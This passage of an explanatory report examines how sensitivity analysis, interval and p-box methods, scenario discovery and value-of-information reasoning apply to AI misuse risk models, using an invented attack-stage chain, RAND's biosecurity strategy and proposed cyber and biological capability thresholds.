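Suppose the expert on delivery in the invented example chain gives a range of about 0.07 to 0.14 instead of 0.02 to 0.5. The median is still 0.1 and the medians still multiply to 0.0006, but the ranking reverses.

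| Stage | Share of log variance, delivery 0.02 to 0.5 | Share of log variance, delivery 0.07 to 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 80% | 16% |
| Acquire | 15% | 64% |
| Plan, build, avoid detection | 1.5% each | 6.6% each |

If the wide range better reflected what is known, the expert's overconfidence has made the ranking understate the most important uncertainty in the model, and an analyst who trusts the ranking will study acquisition instead. The narrow range also lowers expected harm by about a third, because the mean of a log-uniform distribution rises with its width.

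Overconfidence changes the stages' shares of the uncertainty only when it is uneven. If every range covered half the orders of magnitude it should, the shares would be the same as with the correct ranges. But experts get feedback on only some stages. Somebody who has trained novices in a laboratory has seen how often they fail, while hardly anyone has seen an attacker attempt delivery. The ranges for the stages people know least about may therefore be the most likely to be too narrow.

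### Varying the distributions

One response is to treat the input distributions as uncertain too. Meynaoui, Marrel and Laurent (2022), in *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators*, describe the direct way to do this, with two nested loops:

1. In the outer loop, the analyst draws a distribution for each input from a set of plausible ones.
2. In the inner loop, the analyst runs an ordinary sensitivity analysis with those distributions and records the result.
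3. After many repetitions, the analyst checks how much the results changed, and which input's distribution was responsible.

Suppose that, in the example chain, the ratio of delivery's highest value to its lowest is between 2 and 100, and the same ratio for acquisition is between 2 and 8. If both ratios are log-uniform and both medians are fixed, acquisition outranks delivery in about 18% of draws. Delivery always ranks first if its ratio is above 8, whereas learning acquisition's ratio could raise the chance that acquisition outranks delivery to at most about 35%. An analyst who wants a firmer ranking should therefore first ask how wide delivery's range should be.

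The 18% is only as reliable as the limits of 2, 100 and 8, which are also guesses. If the upper limit on delivery's ratio were 25, the figure would be 27%. A third level of analysis could vary those limits, but that would require more guesses.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a related check on a model's quality, which is whether the order of importance stays the same when different people supply the inputs. They caution that passing this check doesn't show the model represents real risk. For example, if all the experts are overconfident about delivery, the order will be wrong even though it is stable.

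Nested loops are practical for a chain but not for a large simulation. Meynaoui and colleagues studied a reactor accident in which the coolant pumps lose power and the shutdown systems fail. Each simulation takes two to three hours, so a nested version with 200 sets of distributions and 1,000 runs per set would take a single computer about half a century. They instead made 1,000 runs in total, drawing the inputs from a mixture of all the candidate distributions, and reweighted those runs to represent each set in turn. In a simpler test with 1,026 runs, reweighting ranked the inputs' distributions correctly by influence at least 99% of the time, compared with 67.5% for nested loops.

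In the reactor model, one input (a measure of how quickly the coolant flow falls) ranked first under all 200 sets. But uncertainty about a different input's distribution changed the sensitivity results most, so the input that most affects the output need not be the one whose distribution most needs study. The stable first place gives only limited reassurance, because the researchers varied one parameter of each distribution and never moved the ends of the ranges.

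*Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) mentions the shortcut of adding the distributions' uncertain parameters to the model as extra inputs and running a single analysis. This gives one ranking that accounts for uncertainty about the distributions, but the analyst can't tell from it how often the ranking would have changed under different distributions.

### Looking for the worst change

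Counting ranking reversals requires a probability for each candidate distribution. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, avoid this by searching for the small changes to the input distributions that most alter a Sobol index. Their main example simulates a spreading contaminant with nine inputs, each uniform within 30% of its central value. Source strength ranked first but dropped to fifth under the changes that reduced its index most, even though every input stayed within its original range. Three other inputs had little influence regardless of the changes.

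A similar reversal can occur in the example chain even if the ends of every range stay the same. Suppose the delivery expert thinks values near 0.1 are most likely, with the likelihood falling linearly on a log scale to zero at both ends of the range. Suppose also that half the acquisition experts are certain of 0.15 and half are certain of 0.6. Acquisition then accounts for 50% of the log variance and delivery for 45%. Readers could not detect this reversal from the ranges alone.

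Hart and Gremaud stop their search when the reweighted estimates become too noisy, regardless of how wrong the analyst's guesses might be. Larger changes to those guesses could be just as plausible, and a ranking that holds throughout the search might not hold under them.

Perturbed-law indices measure how far some feature of the output moves when the analyst alters one input's distribution by a set amount. It is hard to decide what counts as the same amount for two different distributions. Early versions shifted the mean or the variance, which Gauchy, Stenger and colleagues (2020) call an essentially arbitrary choice in *An Information Geometry Approach to Robustness Analysis*. They instead use the Fisher distance, which reflects how easily an analyst could use data to tell two distributions apart. For each input, they try 100 distributions at the same distance from the original and record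 the largest rise and the largest fall in the output's 95th percentile.

They tested this on a simulated loss-of-coolant accident with seven uncertain inputs. The two inputs ranked most influential were not the same two that an earlier method of perturbing the distributions had identified, so the ranking depended partly on the choice of perturbation method.

In a chain, the ranking can depend entirely on the ranges the analyst chooses. If the analyst shifts every stage's mean by the same percentage, all five stages tie, as they did in the simplest sweep. The tie breaks only when the analyst decides that some means could be further off than others.

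Gauchy and colleagues also assume that the ends of each range are certain. Engineers can defend this assumption for a friction coefficient, which has physical limits. But for the delivery stage, the ends of the ranges are the part most open to doubt.

### Bounds instead of distributions

An analyst can also use interval analysis, which assumes no distribution within each range and carries only the lowest and highest values through the formula. For the example chain, it gives a success probability between about 0.00003 and 0.012, so the upper bound is 381 times the lower. These bounds hold for every distribution within the ranges and for every correlation between the stages.

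If the analyst knows more about some stages than others, using an interval for every stage discards information. A probability box, or p-box, can represent both the better-known and the lesser-known stages. Its two curves give the lowest and highest plausible probability that a quantity is at or below each value. If the curves coincide, the p-box is an ordinary distribution, and if the analyst knows only a range, it is an interval. *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2016) calls a p-box free if it admits any cumulative distribution that fits between the curves. A parametric p-box admits only a single family of distributions, such as normal distributions whose mean lies between two limits.

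Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, explain how to calculate with p-boxes. The method uses probability theory for chance variation and interval arithmetic for ignorance. When every input has a precise distribution, it gives the same answer as a Monte Carlo simulation.

Suppose the analyst of the example chain accepts the log-uniform distributions for four stages but will say only that delivery lies between 0.02 and 0.5. In the earlier simulation, the chance that the success probability exceeds 0.003 was 5.9%. Now that chance could be anywhere from 0%, if delivery is at its lowest value, to 50%, if it is at its highest. The 5.9% figure depended heavily on the log-uniform distribution assumed for delivery, which nobody had evidence for.

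Ferson and Tucker rank inputs by "pinching" them. The analyst pretends to know more about one input, recalculates, and measures how much narrower the output becomes. The analyst can replace the input with a single value, remove only the ignorance and leave a precise distribution, or remove only the chance variation and leave the ignorance.

| Stage fixed at its median | Highest ÷ lowest product | Cut in the width of the interval |
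|---|---|---|
| None | 381 | 0% |
| Deliver | 15 | 81% |
| Acquire | 95 | 50% |
| Plan, build or avoid detection | 244 | 20% |

The last column measures width by subtraction, so the result depends on the value at which the analyst fixes the stage. Fixing delivery at 0.5, rather than 0.1, cuts the width by only 6%, less than fixing building at its median does. Measured as a ratio, the width is 15 whatever value the analyst chooses for delivery. Ferson and Tucker acknowledge that pinching requires the analyst to choose both how to reduce the uncertainty hypothetically and how to measure what remains, and they doubt that variance is always the best measure.

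*Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)* (2017) also extends Sobol indices to p-boxes. The extension can't help much if the analyst knows only ranges. Delivery might be fixed at one value while the other stages vary, or the reverse, so delivery's share of the variance could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Ferson and Tucker acknowledge that a p-box often contains distributions an expert would reject as far-fetched. The bounds may also be wider than the evidence warrants when an uncertain quantity appears several times in a calculation. A plain chain avoids this because each stage probability appears once, but a capability variable shared by every stage could bring the problem back. For a black-box simulation, whose internal steps the analyst can't see, sampling gives approximate bounds without a guarantee.

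The more common problem with a misuse model is that correct bounds can be too wide to use. If the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of 100 and the average deaths per success run from 0.4 million to 4.5 million, as in Righetti's comparison, the bounds on expected deaths in the example chain span a factor of more than 400,000. Still, Ferson and Tucker report that even very uncertain inputs have clear implications for decisions surprisingly often, because the whole interval lies on one side of the decision threshold. An official who would act only if the success probability exceeded 0.02 can decide not to act, since the example chain's upper bound is 0.012, but the interval doesn't settle the decision for an official whose threshold is 0.001.

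Bounds also do not protect against an overconfident expert. If the expert puts delivery between 0.07 and 0.14, the whole interval spans a factor of about 31. Fixing delivery halves this to 15, while fixing acquisition cuts it to 8, so acquisition ranks first again.

### The dispute over uniform distributions

When an expert gives only a range, many analysts enter a uniform distribution. Meynaoui and colleagues do so in one of their examples, citing the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, analysts choose the distribution that adds the least information to what the expert said, which is the uniform distribution when the expert gave only a range.

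Critics of the practice, Ferson among them, object that "every value is equally likely" is a claim about the world, while "I know only the limits" is not. The claim also changes with the units. For the delivery stage, a success probability between 0.02 and 0.5 is the same as an average of between 2 and 50 attempts per success. An analyst could spread the likelihood evenly in at least three ways:

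| Spread evenly over | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| The probability | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Its logarithm | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The average number of attempts per success | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Each row is uniform on some scale and expresses the same ignorance, but expected harm is nearly four times as high with the first as with the third. Maximum entropy doesn't give a unique way to choose among them, because for a continuous quantity the resulting distribution depends on the scale the analyst starts from.

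The objection grows stronger when several such inputs are multiplied. In the example chain, only about one draw in 300 exceeds half of the highest possible product. An analyst who knew only the upper and lower limits of five inputs therefore ends up nearly certain that the risk is not in the upper half of its interval. That confidence comes from the assumed distribution shapes and independence, and interval analysis never produces it.

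Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, can answer that experts usually know more than an interval can express. Somebody who gives a range of 0.02 to 0.5 for delivery would probably not bet at even odds that the true value is above the midpoint, 0.26. Intervals are also falsely precise at their ends. Treating 0.50 as possible and 0.51 as impossible is a stronger claim than the one about the middle of the range that the analyst wanted to avoid. And people who must choose between two safeguards usually end up acting as if some probabilities were more plausible than others.

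The two camps are closer in practice than this suggests. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis Using Fuzzy Influence Diagrams* (2013) points out that Bayesians routinely test deviations from their point probabilities. Ferson and Tucker describe their method as very similar in spirit to robust Bayesian analysis, which repeats a calculation for a whole class of distributions.

For a misuse model, the critics are right to object to the uniform distribution as a default, and the Bayesians are right that expected harm can't be calculated without some distribution. An analyst can try intervals first. If the intervals are enough to settle the question, the shape of the distributions doesn't matter. Otherwise, the answer depends on a shape somebody chose, and readers should see the results for at least two shapes.

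### Searching for the conditions behind a conclusion

An analyst can also run a sensitivity analysis backwards, by picking a conclusion and searching for the input values under which it holds. Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation named this approach exploratory modelling in the early 1990s. The analyst runs the model for many combinations of inputs without treating any of them as the forecast.

In the example chain, suppose the conclusion is that an attempt succeeds with a probability of no more than 0.001. The four stages other than delivery multiply to at most 0.0234, so the conclusion holds for any combination of their values as long as delivery stays below about 0.043. Calculating this threshold doesn't require a distribution for any stage. It doesn't use delivery's own range either, so an error in the expert's range of 0.07 to 0.14 wouldn't change the threshold. A reviewer can therefore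 judge whether delivery is below 0.043 without having to ask how uncertain it is.

No other stage can provide this guarantee within its range. Even with acquisition at its lowest value of 0.15, the product can reach 0.0029.

The same search works on a ranking. Acquisition's highest plausible value is four times its lowest, so delivery ranks first by width of range as long as its own ratio is above 4. Reviewers who disagree about whether delivery's ratio is 10 or 100 can still agree that it ranks first.

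Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, applies this search to policies. The analyst tests a proposed policy against many combinations of inputs, looks for the conditions in which it fails, and tries to amend it. Suppose a safeguard holds acquisition at 0.15. Success can then exceed 0.001 only if delivery succeeds more than 17% of the time, so the people who would pay for the safeguard can argue about that figure. A safeguard that held delivery at 0.04 would keep success below 0.001 in every combination.

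Simple algebra finds these conditions in a chain. Larger models need a search algorithm, and the usual one is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Its use on simulated futures goes by the name of scenario discovery:

1. The analyst runs the model for many combinations of inputs and marks the runs of interest, such as those with a success probability above 0.001.
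2. The algorithm starts with a box that contains every run. For each input, it tries cutting off a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the runs, from the low end or the high end.
3. It makes the cut that leaves the largest share of marked runs in the box, then repeats the process on what remains.
4. The analyst chooses one of the resulting boxes. A good box has high coverage (it contains most of the marked runs) and high density (most of the runs inside it are marked), and it restricts only a few inputs.

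The method is called patient because each cut is small, which limits the damage from an unlucky early choice. If one box leaves out too many marked runs, the algorithm can remove the runs it has already captured and search for another box.

If the analyst spreads the example chain's runs evenly over the log scale, about 34% of them exceed 0.001. The first slice removed is the one with the lowest delivery values, because none of its runs exceeds 0.001. The table shows two boxes the analyst might consider.

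| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 100% | 34% |
| Delivery above 0.2 | 73% | 88% |
| Delivery above 0.2 and acquisition above 0.2 | 63% | 95% |

The second restriction raises the box's density, the share of its runs that are marked, but loses a tenth of the marked runs. There is no correct choice between the two boxes. The one with a single condition is easier to explain, and the denser one supports a firmer statement about the runs inside it.

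Benjamin Bryant and Lempert applied scenario discovery to a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its energy from renewable sources by 2025. They searched the simulated futures for combinations of conditions that would make the policy expensive. Experts disagreed about inputs to the energy model, as they do about inputs to a misuse model, but market and price data could be used to set plausible limits for the energy model.

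Scenario discovery does not estimate how likely the dangerous conditions are. Coverage and density depend on how the analyst spread the runs, even though they look like probabilities. Spreading delivery evenly over a linear scale would place 62.5% of the runs above 0.2, instead of 28%, which would change coverage and density but not the boundary at 0.043.

That boundary still depends on the upper limits of the other four stages. If acquisition could succeed 90% of the time instead of 60%, delivery would have to stay below 0.028. If the analyst trusts none of the upper limits, delivery would have to stay below 0.001, as would any stage in any chain.

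## From a ranking to a decision

An official deciding whether to pay for a safeguard can sometimes ignore the stage at the top of a sensitivity ranking. If the safeguard is worth its price at every plausible value of that stage, learning more about the stage would change the estimated risk but not the decision. Decision analysts therefore rank inputs by how much learning each one's true value before deciding would improve the outcome on average.

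### The value of learning one stage

This measure is the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. It is "partial" because the decision maker learns only one input, and "perfect" because they learn it exactly. If a is the action and L(a) is the total loss, counting both the harm and the cost of the action, then:

**EVPPI(pᵢ) = minₐ E[L(a)] − E[ minₐ E[L(a) | pᵢ] ]**

The first term is the expected loss from the best choice available now. The second is the expected loss if the decision maker learns pᵢ before choosing.

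Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm is 1 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, depending on one unknown stage. A safeguard costs 5 in the same units and removes 80% of the harm.

1. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9.
2. With it, the expected loss is 5 + 0.2 × 10.9 = 7.18, so someone who has to choose now should buy it.
3. Someone who learned the stage first would skip the safeguard in the low case and lose 1. In the high case they would buy it and lose 5 + 20 = 25. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4.
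4. The information is worth 7.18 − 3.4 = 3.78.

All of this gain comes from the low case, where the information prevents a wasted purchase. If the safeguard costs only 0.1, buying it is right in both cases, so the information is worth nothing.

| Cost of safeguard | Best choice now | Value of learning the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Buy | 0 |
| 5 | Buy | 3.78 |
| 8.72 | Either | 7.13 |
| 40 | Don't buy | 4 |
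| 90 | Don't buy | 0 |

The uncertainty is the same in every row, and the unknown stage accounts for all of it, so its Sobol index is always 100%. Information about that stage is worth most when the two choices look equally good.

Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, apply EVPPI to an engineer's choice between accepting a structure and replacing it. In one of their examples, a failure costs 100 times as much as a replacement, so replacement has the lower expected cost if the probability of failure exceeds 1%. The estimated probability is 0.74%, so learning an input's true value is worth something only if it could raise the estimate above 1%. The paper also shows that if the loss is the squared error of a published estimate, EVPPI divided by the variance is the first-order Sobol index. A Sobol ranking therefore suits someone whose only task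 is to publish an accurate number.

Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Value of Information* that the EVPPI for an input is an upper limit on the value of any data that inform only that input. Suppose an imperfect study of the unknown stage flags 80% of high-harm cases and wrongly flags 10% of low-harm ones. With the safeguard priced at 5, the study is worth 1.90, about half the limit. If it flagged only 50% of high-harm cases, it would be worth nothing, because no result could change the decision. Expected harm after a reassuring result would still be 6.8, enough to justify the safeguard.

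### An influential stage that is not worth studying

Delivery accounts for 80% of the log variance in the invented example chain, but learning its probability would not help an official choose between two equally expensive safeguards for acquisition. One safeguard halves the acquisition probability, and the other holds it at 0.15. The delivery probability multiplies the remaining risk by the same amount under both. Learning the acquisition probability could help the official choose, because halving works better below 0.3 and the fixed limit works better above it. Knowing it would lower the remaining risk by 14% on average.

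Two stages can also be worth studying together when neither is worth studying alone. Suppose a safeguard is worth buying only if the expected success probability exceeds 0.004. The example chain's mean is about 0.001. Learning the true value for delivery alone could raise the mean to at most 0.0033, and learning the value for acquisition alone could raise it to at most 0.0018, so neither result could justify buying the safeguard. If both values were at the top of their ranges, the mean would be 0.0062, which exceeds the threshold. An analyst who assessed the stages one at a time would therefore wrongly advise against any research.

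### Stages that nobody can measure in time

EVPPI is calculated as if a parameter's exact value could be learned. No ethical trial can show how often attackers would succeed at delivery, so a high EVPPI for that stage is not a reason to fund a study of it. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, says that end-to-end risk is really hard to test and that researchers rely on snapshots of parts of the pathway. An analyst can still calculate the value of each feasible partial study, or look for a safeguard that is worthwhile whatever the unmeasured parameter's value is.

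Delaying the safeguard to wait for a study also adds to the expected loss. Suppose the figures in the first example are annual and the study takes a year. An official who waits without the safeguard expects to lose 10.9 that year instead of 7.18. The difference, 3.72, is almost as much as the information would save in the following year. If the safeguard can be cancelled, the official can avoid this extra loss by buying it now and cancelling it if the study is reassuring.

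The official loses that option when a safeguard takes longer to build than the study takes to run, because they have to commit before the results arrive. RAND (2026) warns that some biosecurity safeguards will take years to build and test, and that waiting for undeniable evidence would leave a dangerous gap.

### Which stage to guard

An analyst can choose safeguards by comparing how much risk each one removes per unit of cost. In a chain, cutting any stage's probability by 40% cuts the risk by 40%, however hard or uncertain that stage is. The choice therefore depends on how much each safeguard can cut a stage's probability, after allowing for attackers who switch to another route, and on what the safeguard costs. The cuts and costs below are invented.

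| Stage | Achievable cut in risk | Cost | Cut per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid detection | 40% | 2 | 20% |
| Acquire | 60% | 5 | 12% |
| Plan | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Deliver | 20% | 10 | 2% |
| Build | 5% | 4 | 1.25% |

Avoiding detection is the best stage to spend money on, although it led none of the earlier rankings. The two worst are delivery, which was the most uncertain stage, and building, which was the hardest.

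The ranking can mislead an official with a fixed budget. An official with 5 units to spend who buys from the top of the table gets detection and then planning, which together cut the risk by 46% and leave 2 units unspent. Spending all 5 units on acquisition instead cuts it by 60%. The reductions also overlap, so the safeguards for detection and acquisition together cut the risk by 76%, less than the 100% obtained by adding their separate reductions.

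### RAND's layered strategy

RAND's August 2026 biosecurity strategy is a qualitative version of this comparison. The host of a RAND podcast (2026) says the strategy focuses on the worst cases, events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the researchers assessed what different kinds of attackers could do at each step and how safeguards might obstruct them. The nine measures they recommend act on different parts of the expected-harm formula.

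| Measures | Part of the formula they mainly affect |
|---|---|
| Three that restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | Planning and building |
| One that expands screening of biological products and customers | Acquisition |
| Two that monitor AI use and share warning signs | Avoiding detection |
| Three that deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Number of attempts and harm per success |

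A ranking of stages leaves out the last three measures entirely, because they act on factors outside the chain.

RAND's main argument for using several layers is that attackers differ. Access controls might stop a lone individual, but a state programme can work around them, and perhaps only a higher chance of being identified would deter it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that individuals and states each account for half the risk, and that an access control removes 80% of the risk from individuals. A second control that removed 80% of the remaining risk from individuals would cut the original total by another 8%. Deterrence that halved the risk from states would cut it by 25%. The best safeguard to add second may therefore be one that would have ranked below both access controls if chosen first.

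Other layers make each other more effective. A pattern of behaviour may look harmless to each company that sees part of it and become suspicious only when the companies combine their records. Sharing warning signs achieves little unless somebody is monitoring, but it makes monitoring more effective, so scoring each measure alone would undervalue both.

The measures' costs and side effects are harder to compare. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that restricting public biological data could slow science. Guerra's answer is tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets. RAND also finds that several measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone, so the achievable cut depends on other governments. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes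 a May 2026 workshop where 15 policy experts worked on the resources, dependencies and trade-offs of each proposed measure. An analyst would need that kind of detail before filling in a cost column.

### A cyber threshold and the estimate behind it

AI companies also use risk models to set thresholds, the capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards, and these thresholds differ between companies. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulated network attack in two of ten trials, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten in the more recent of two evaluations. OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold, and the company added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so Claude Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no action under it.

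Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard, under which a company must strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. To keep one lucky run from triggering this rule, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval they chose is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run is still enough. They are right to insist on fixing the number of trials in advance, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would have about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten trials and a 63% chance in 100.

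Their estimate of expected harm starts from about $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses, which they divided among ten types of attack. They chose illustrative values for how many attempts AI would add and how often those would succeed. For ransomware against large companies, they assume that AI adds 10% to a baseline of 50,000 attempts, and that 60% of the added attempts succeed and cause $4 million in harm each, which gives $12 billion. The total for all ten types is the $67.9 billion described earlier.

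The threshold measures the model's ability to complete the network attack, but knowing the completion rate doesn't help decide whether public release exceeds the $1 billion reference level. Even if the model never completed the attack, the estimated total would be $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other common crime. Anterola and colleagues therefore base the threshold on the change from no completions to some, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

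Their two estimates of the completion rate also differ sevenfold. The simulated network gives 0.60, while multiplying stage probabilities, mostly borrowed from the SaferAI ransomware model, gives 0.084. They use 0.60 and leave the gap as an open question. Using 0.084 would lower the total to about $52.4 billion, which doesn't change the verdict either.

Who can use the model matters much more. The table shows estimates of added annual harm, in billions of dollars, for three values of the cybercrime baseline.

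| Access to the model | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public online access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Company staff only | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

No row crosses $1 billion as the baseline changes. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless rate the baseline as highly important on a scale meant to reflect whether an input could change a verdict. They give the same rating to the effect of access restrictions, which fits the criterion better. At the central baseline, the estimate for vetted users would pass $1 billion if attackers had slightly more than three times the assumed access. The assumed values have no cited source. An audit of how well identity checks and monitoring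 keep attackers out would therefore be more useful than a better count of cybercrime losses. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

### Is the cyber estimate conservative?

Anterola and colleagues call their estimate conservative about the number of attacks, meaning it is probably too low. They assume that AI adds a fixed share to existing attempts, while fully autonomous systems could launch far more. They don't claim to be conservative about success rates, which they already raise for the three lower tiers of attacker. They also ignore AI's benefits to defenders, which makes the estimate too high.

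They describe the total as an upper bound because it leaves out defence, but other errors make it too low, so it isn't one. Another omission that lowers the total is that the higher success rates apply only to the attempts that AI adds. If AI also raised existing phishing attackers' success rate from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion a year instead of $19.2 billion.

### A biological threshold without its main input

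Anterola and colleagues give no number for biology, and they treat this as a finding about the evidence. The main obstacle is that no single existing test covers the full chain, leaves room for stronger models to score higher, and has been validated across companies. No expert panel has published estimates of AI uplift for each stage against a stated baseline, either. Wording is a smaller obstacle, because the three companies in their comparison use similar language for their lower biological thresholds.

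They can therefore describe a threshold but not apply it. An analyst would combine the experts' estimates of uplift in a Monte Carlo simulation. The threshold would be crossed if the 90th percentile of total uplift exceeded a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling, and the uplift was concentrated at the stages with physical or practical barriers.

Using the 90th percentile makes the verdict depend on how wide the experts' ranges are. Suppose the laboratory trial's pooled multiplier, 1.42 with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, were the only uplift at those stages. If it follows a log-normal distribution, its 90th percentile is about 2.1, which would cross the threshold even though the evidence is also consistent with AI making no difference. This may be a sensible precaution, but an expert could reverse the verdict by giving a narrower range around the same central value.

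The restriction to certain stages is harder to defend. Anterola and colleagues want to exclude gains at the informational stages because AI systems already score near the maximum on some of the relevant tests. They argue that such gains leave the overall chance of success unchanged. By the earlier arithmetic, that holds only if attackers would nearly always have passed those stages without AI. A high test score for an AI system can't establish that they would have.

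They do recognise that the physical barriers may not last, because automated laboratories and biological design tools could turn some practical problems into informational ones. They therefore treat the protection from these barriers as an assumption that somebody must keep checking. This check is incomplete because none of their proposed indicators measures delivery directly.

### Bayesian networks and legal requirements

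*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Krystal Jackson and colleagues, January 2026) criticises companies for relying on capability tests and narrow scenarios with weak links to evidence. It recommends basing thresholds on Bayesian networks but does not propose a single threshold. Its worked example is phishing, the kind of common crime that dominates the harmonised estimate but is not part of that estimate's trigger.

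Outsiders can check whether a model completed a fixed test more easily than they can check the many judgments in a network. But a network can represent links that Anterola and colleagues leave out of their model, such as stolen passwords that later make a ransomware attack possible. They recommend a similar structure for a mature version of that model.

California's SB 53 gives developers a good deal of freedom in how they model risk. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, which it defines by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues note that the law penalises developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, not for missing a shared minimum. They also note that their $1 billion reference is an annual total, whereas the law's figure applies to one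 incident, and that a biological threshold designed for pandemics would miss much smaller attacks that the law covers.

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to modelling systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods and to estimating the probability and severity of harm. But the estimate may be qualitative, and if it is purely verbal, an outside analyst has no numbers to vary.

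Developers' published results have a similar limitation. Anterola and colleagues collected biological evidence from system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models. This evidence consists of test scores, uplift ratios and verdicts on thresholds, with no stage probabilities or sensitivity analysis. Anthropic's trials, for example, gave an uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under the preset level of 2, without confidence intervals. Developers may run sensitivity analyses internally, but a reader can't tell from these figures whether a slightly different sample would have changed the verdict.

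## What can be validated when the catastrophe has not happened

If developers published the stage probabilities and ranges behind their verdicts, outsiders could rerun the calculations, but they couldn't tell whether the risk model was right. In other fields, analysts compare predictions with outcomes. Jackson and colleagues give the example of flood models, which insurers can check against flood records. Misuse models have no such record, and waiting for one would defeat their purpose, which is to help prevent the events it would record.

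### Four claims behind the word "valid"

Someone who calls a risk model valid may mean that its arithmetic, inputs, structure or ranking of stages is right, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|
| The arithmetic is right | A second calculation by another person or program |
| The inputs are right | Measurements of single stages under conditions close to those in the model |
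| The structure is right | End-to-end trials, and real incidents in which attackers skipped a stage or took an unlisted route |
| The ranking is right | Depends on what the analyst means by "bottleneck" |

If "bottleneck" means the stage least likely to succeed, we can test a model's choice of bottleneck by looking at where attempts stop. If it means the stage that AI changes most, testing the choice requires trials of every stage, with and without AI. Ranking stages by how uncertain their estimates are describes the analyst's knowledge, so only later measurements can test the ranking. Over many stages, the measured values should land further from the central estimates where the ranges were wide.

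A model can get the end-to-end probability right and still rank the stages wrongly. In the invented example chain, building has a probability of 0.05 and delivery 0.1. If the true values are the other way round, the product is still 0.0006, so the result of a perfect end-to-end trial would match the model's even though the hardest stage is delivery, not building.

The absence of a catastrophe provides little evidence about the total either. For ten attempts a year and a success probability of 0.0006, the earlier calculation gave a 94% chance of a decade without a success. At the bottom of the chain's range, 0.00003, the chance is 99.7%, so a decade without a success barely helps distinguish the two probabilities. It is somewhat stronger evidence against the top of the range, 0.012, where the chance is 30%.

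Failed attempts would be more informative, but mostly about the early stages. In the example chain, about 80 of that decade's 100 attempts would get through planning, 24 through acquisition and one through building. More likely than not, none would reach delivery, the stage with the widest range. Failures are also informative only if somebody records them, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented.

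### Oreskes and the problem of open systems

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make the best-known argument against claims of validity in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of demonstrating that it is true, because such a proof is possible only in a closed system, where every component is known to be correct. Groundwater models, for example, need the properties of rock that nobody has sampled, and each assumption that fills a gap leaves the system open.

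When a model's prediction fails, the analyst knows that something is wrong, but often not whether the fault lies in the main idea or in a supporting assumption. "Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" illustrates this with a promise to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person who made the promise is out because their mother has died. The promise was sincere but didn't allow for that possibility.

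A successful prediction is also hard to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel, as they do when the values for building and delivery are swapped. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since the prediction could have come true for another reason.

A model that fits past data may also predict the future poorly. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models against later events. None of the models had predicted accurately, usually because their basic assumptions about the system were wrong or because conditions changed in ways the modellers hadn't expected. Misuse models are even more vulnerable to such changes because attackers adapt.

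Oreskes and colleagues think observations can confirm a model by degrees, and more strongly when the observations are numerous and varied. They also consider sensitivity analysis a legitimate use of models, because it can show where more data are needed. Stage rankings usually have the same purpose, so this defence applies to them too, provided the parameter ranges are wide enough to show what the analyst doesn't know.

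Modellers have long disagreed about whether models can be validated. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some ecologists called validation essential, others called it impossible, and a further group held that models can only be invalidated. A common reply is to judge a model by its purpose. Jackson and colleagues do this for AI risk, saying the aim is to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not to predict the future perfectly.

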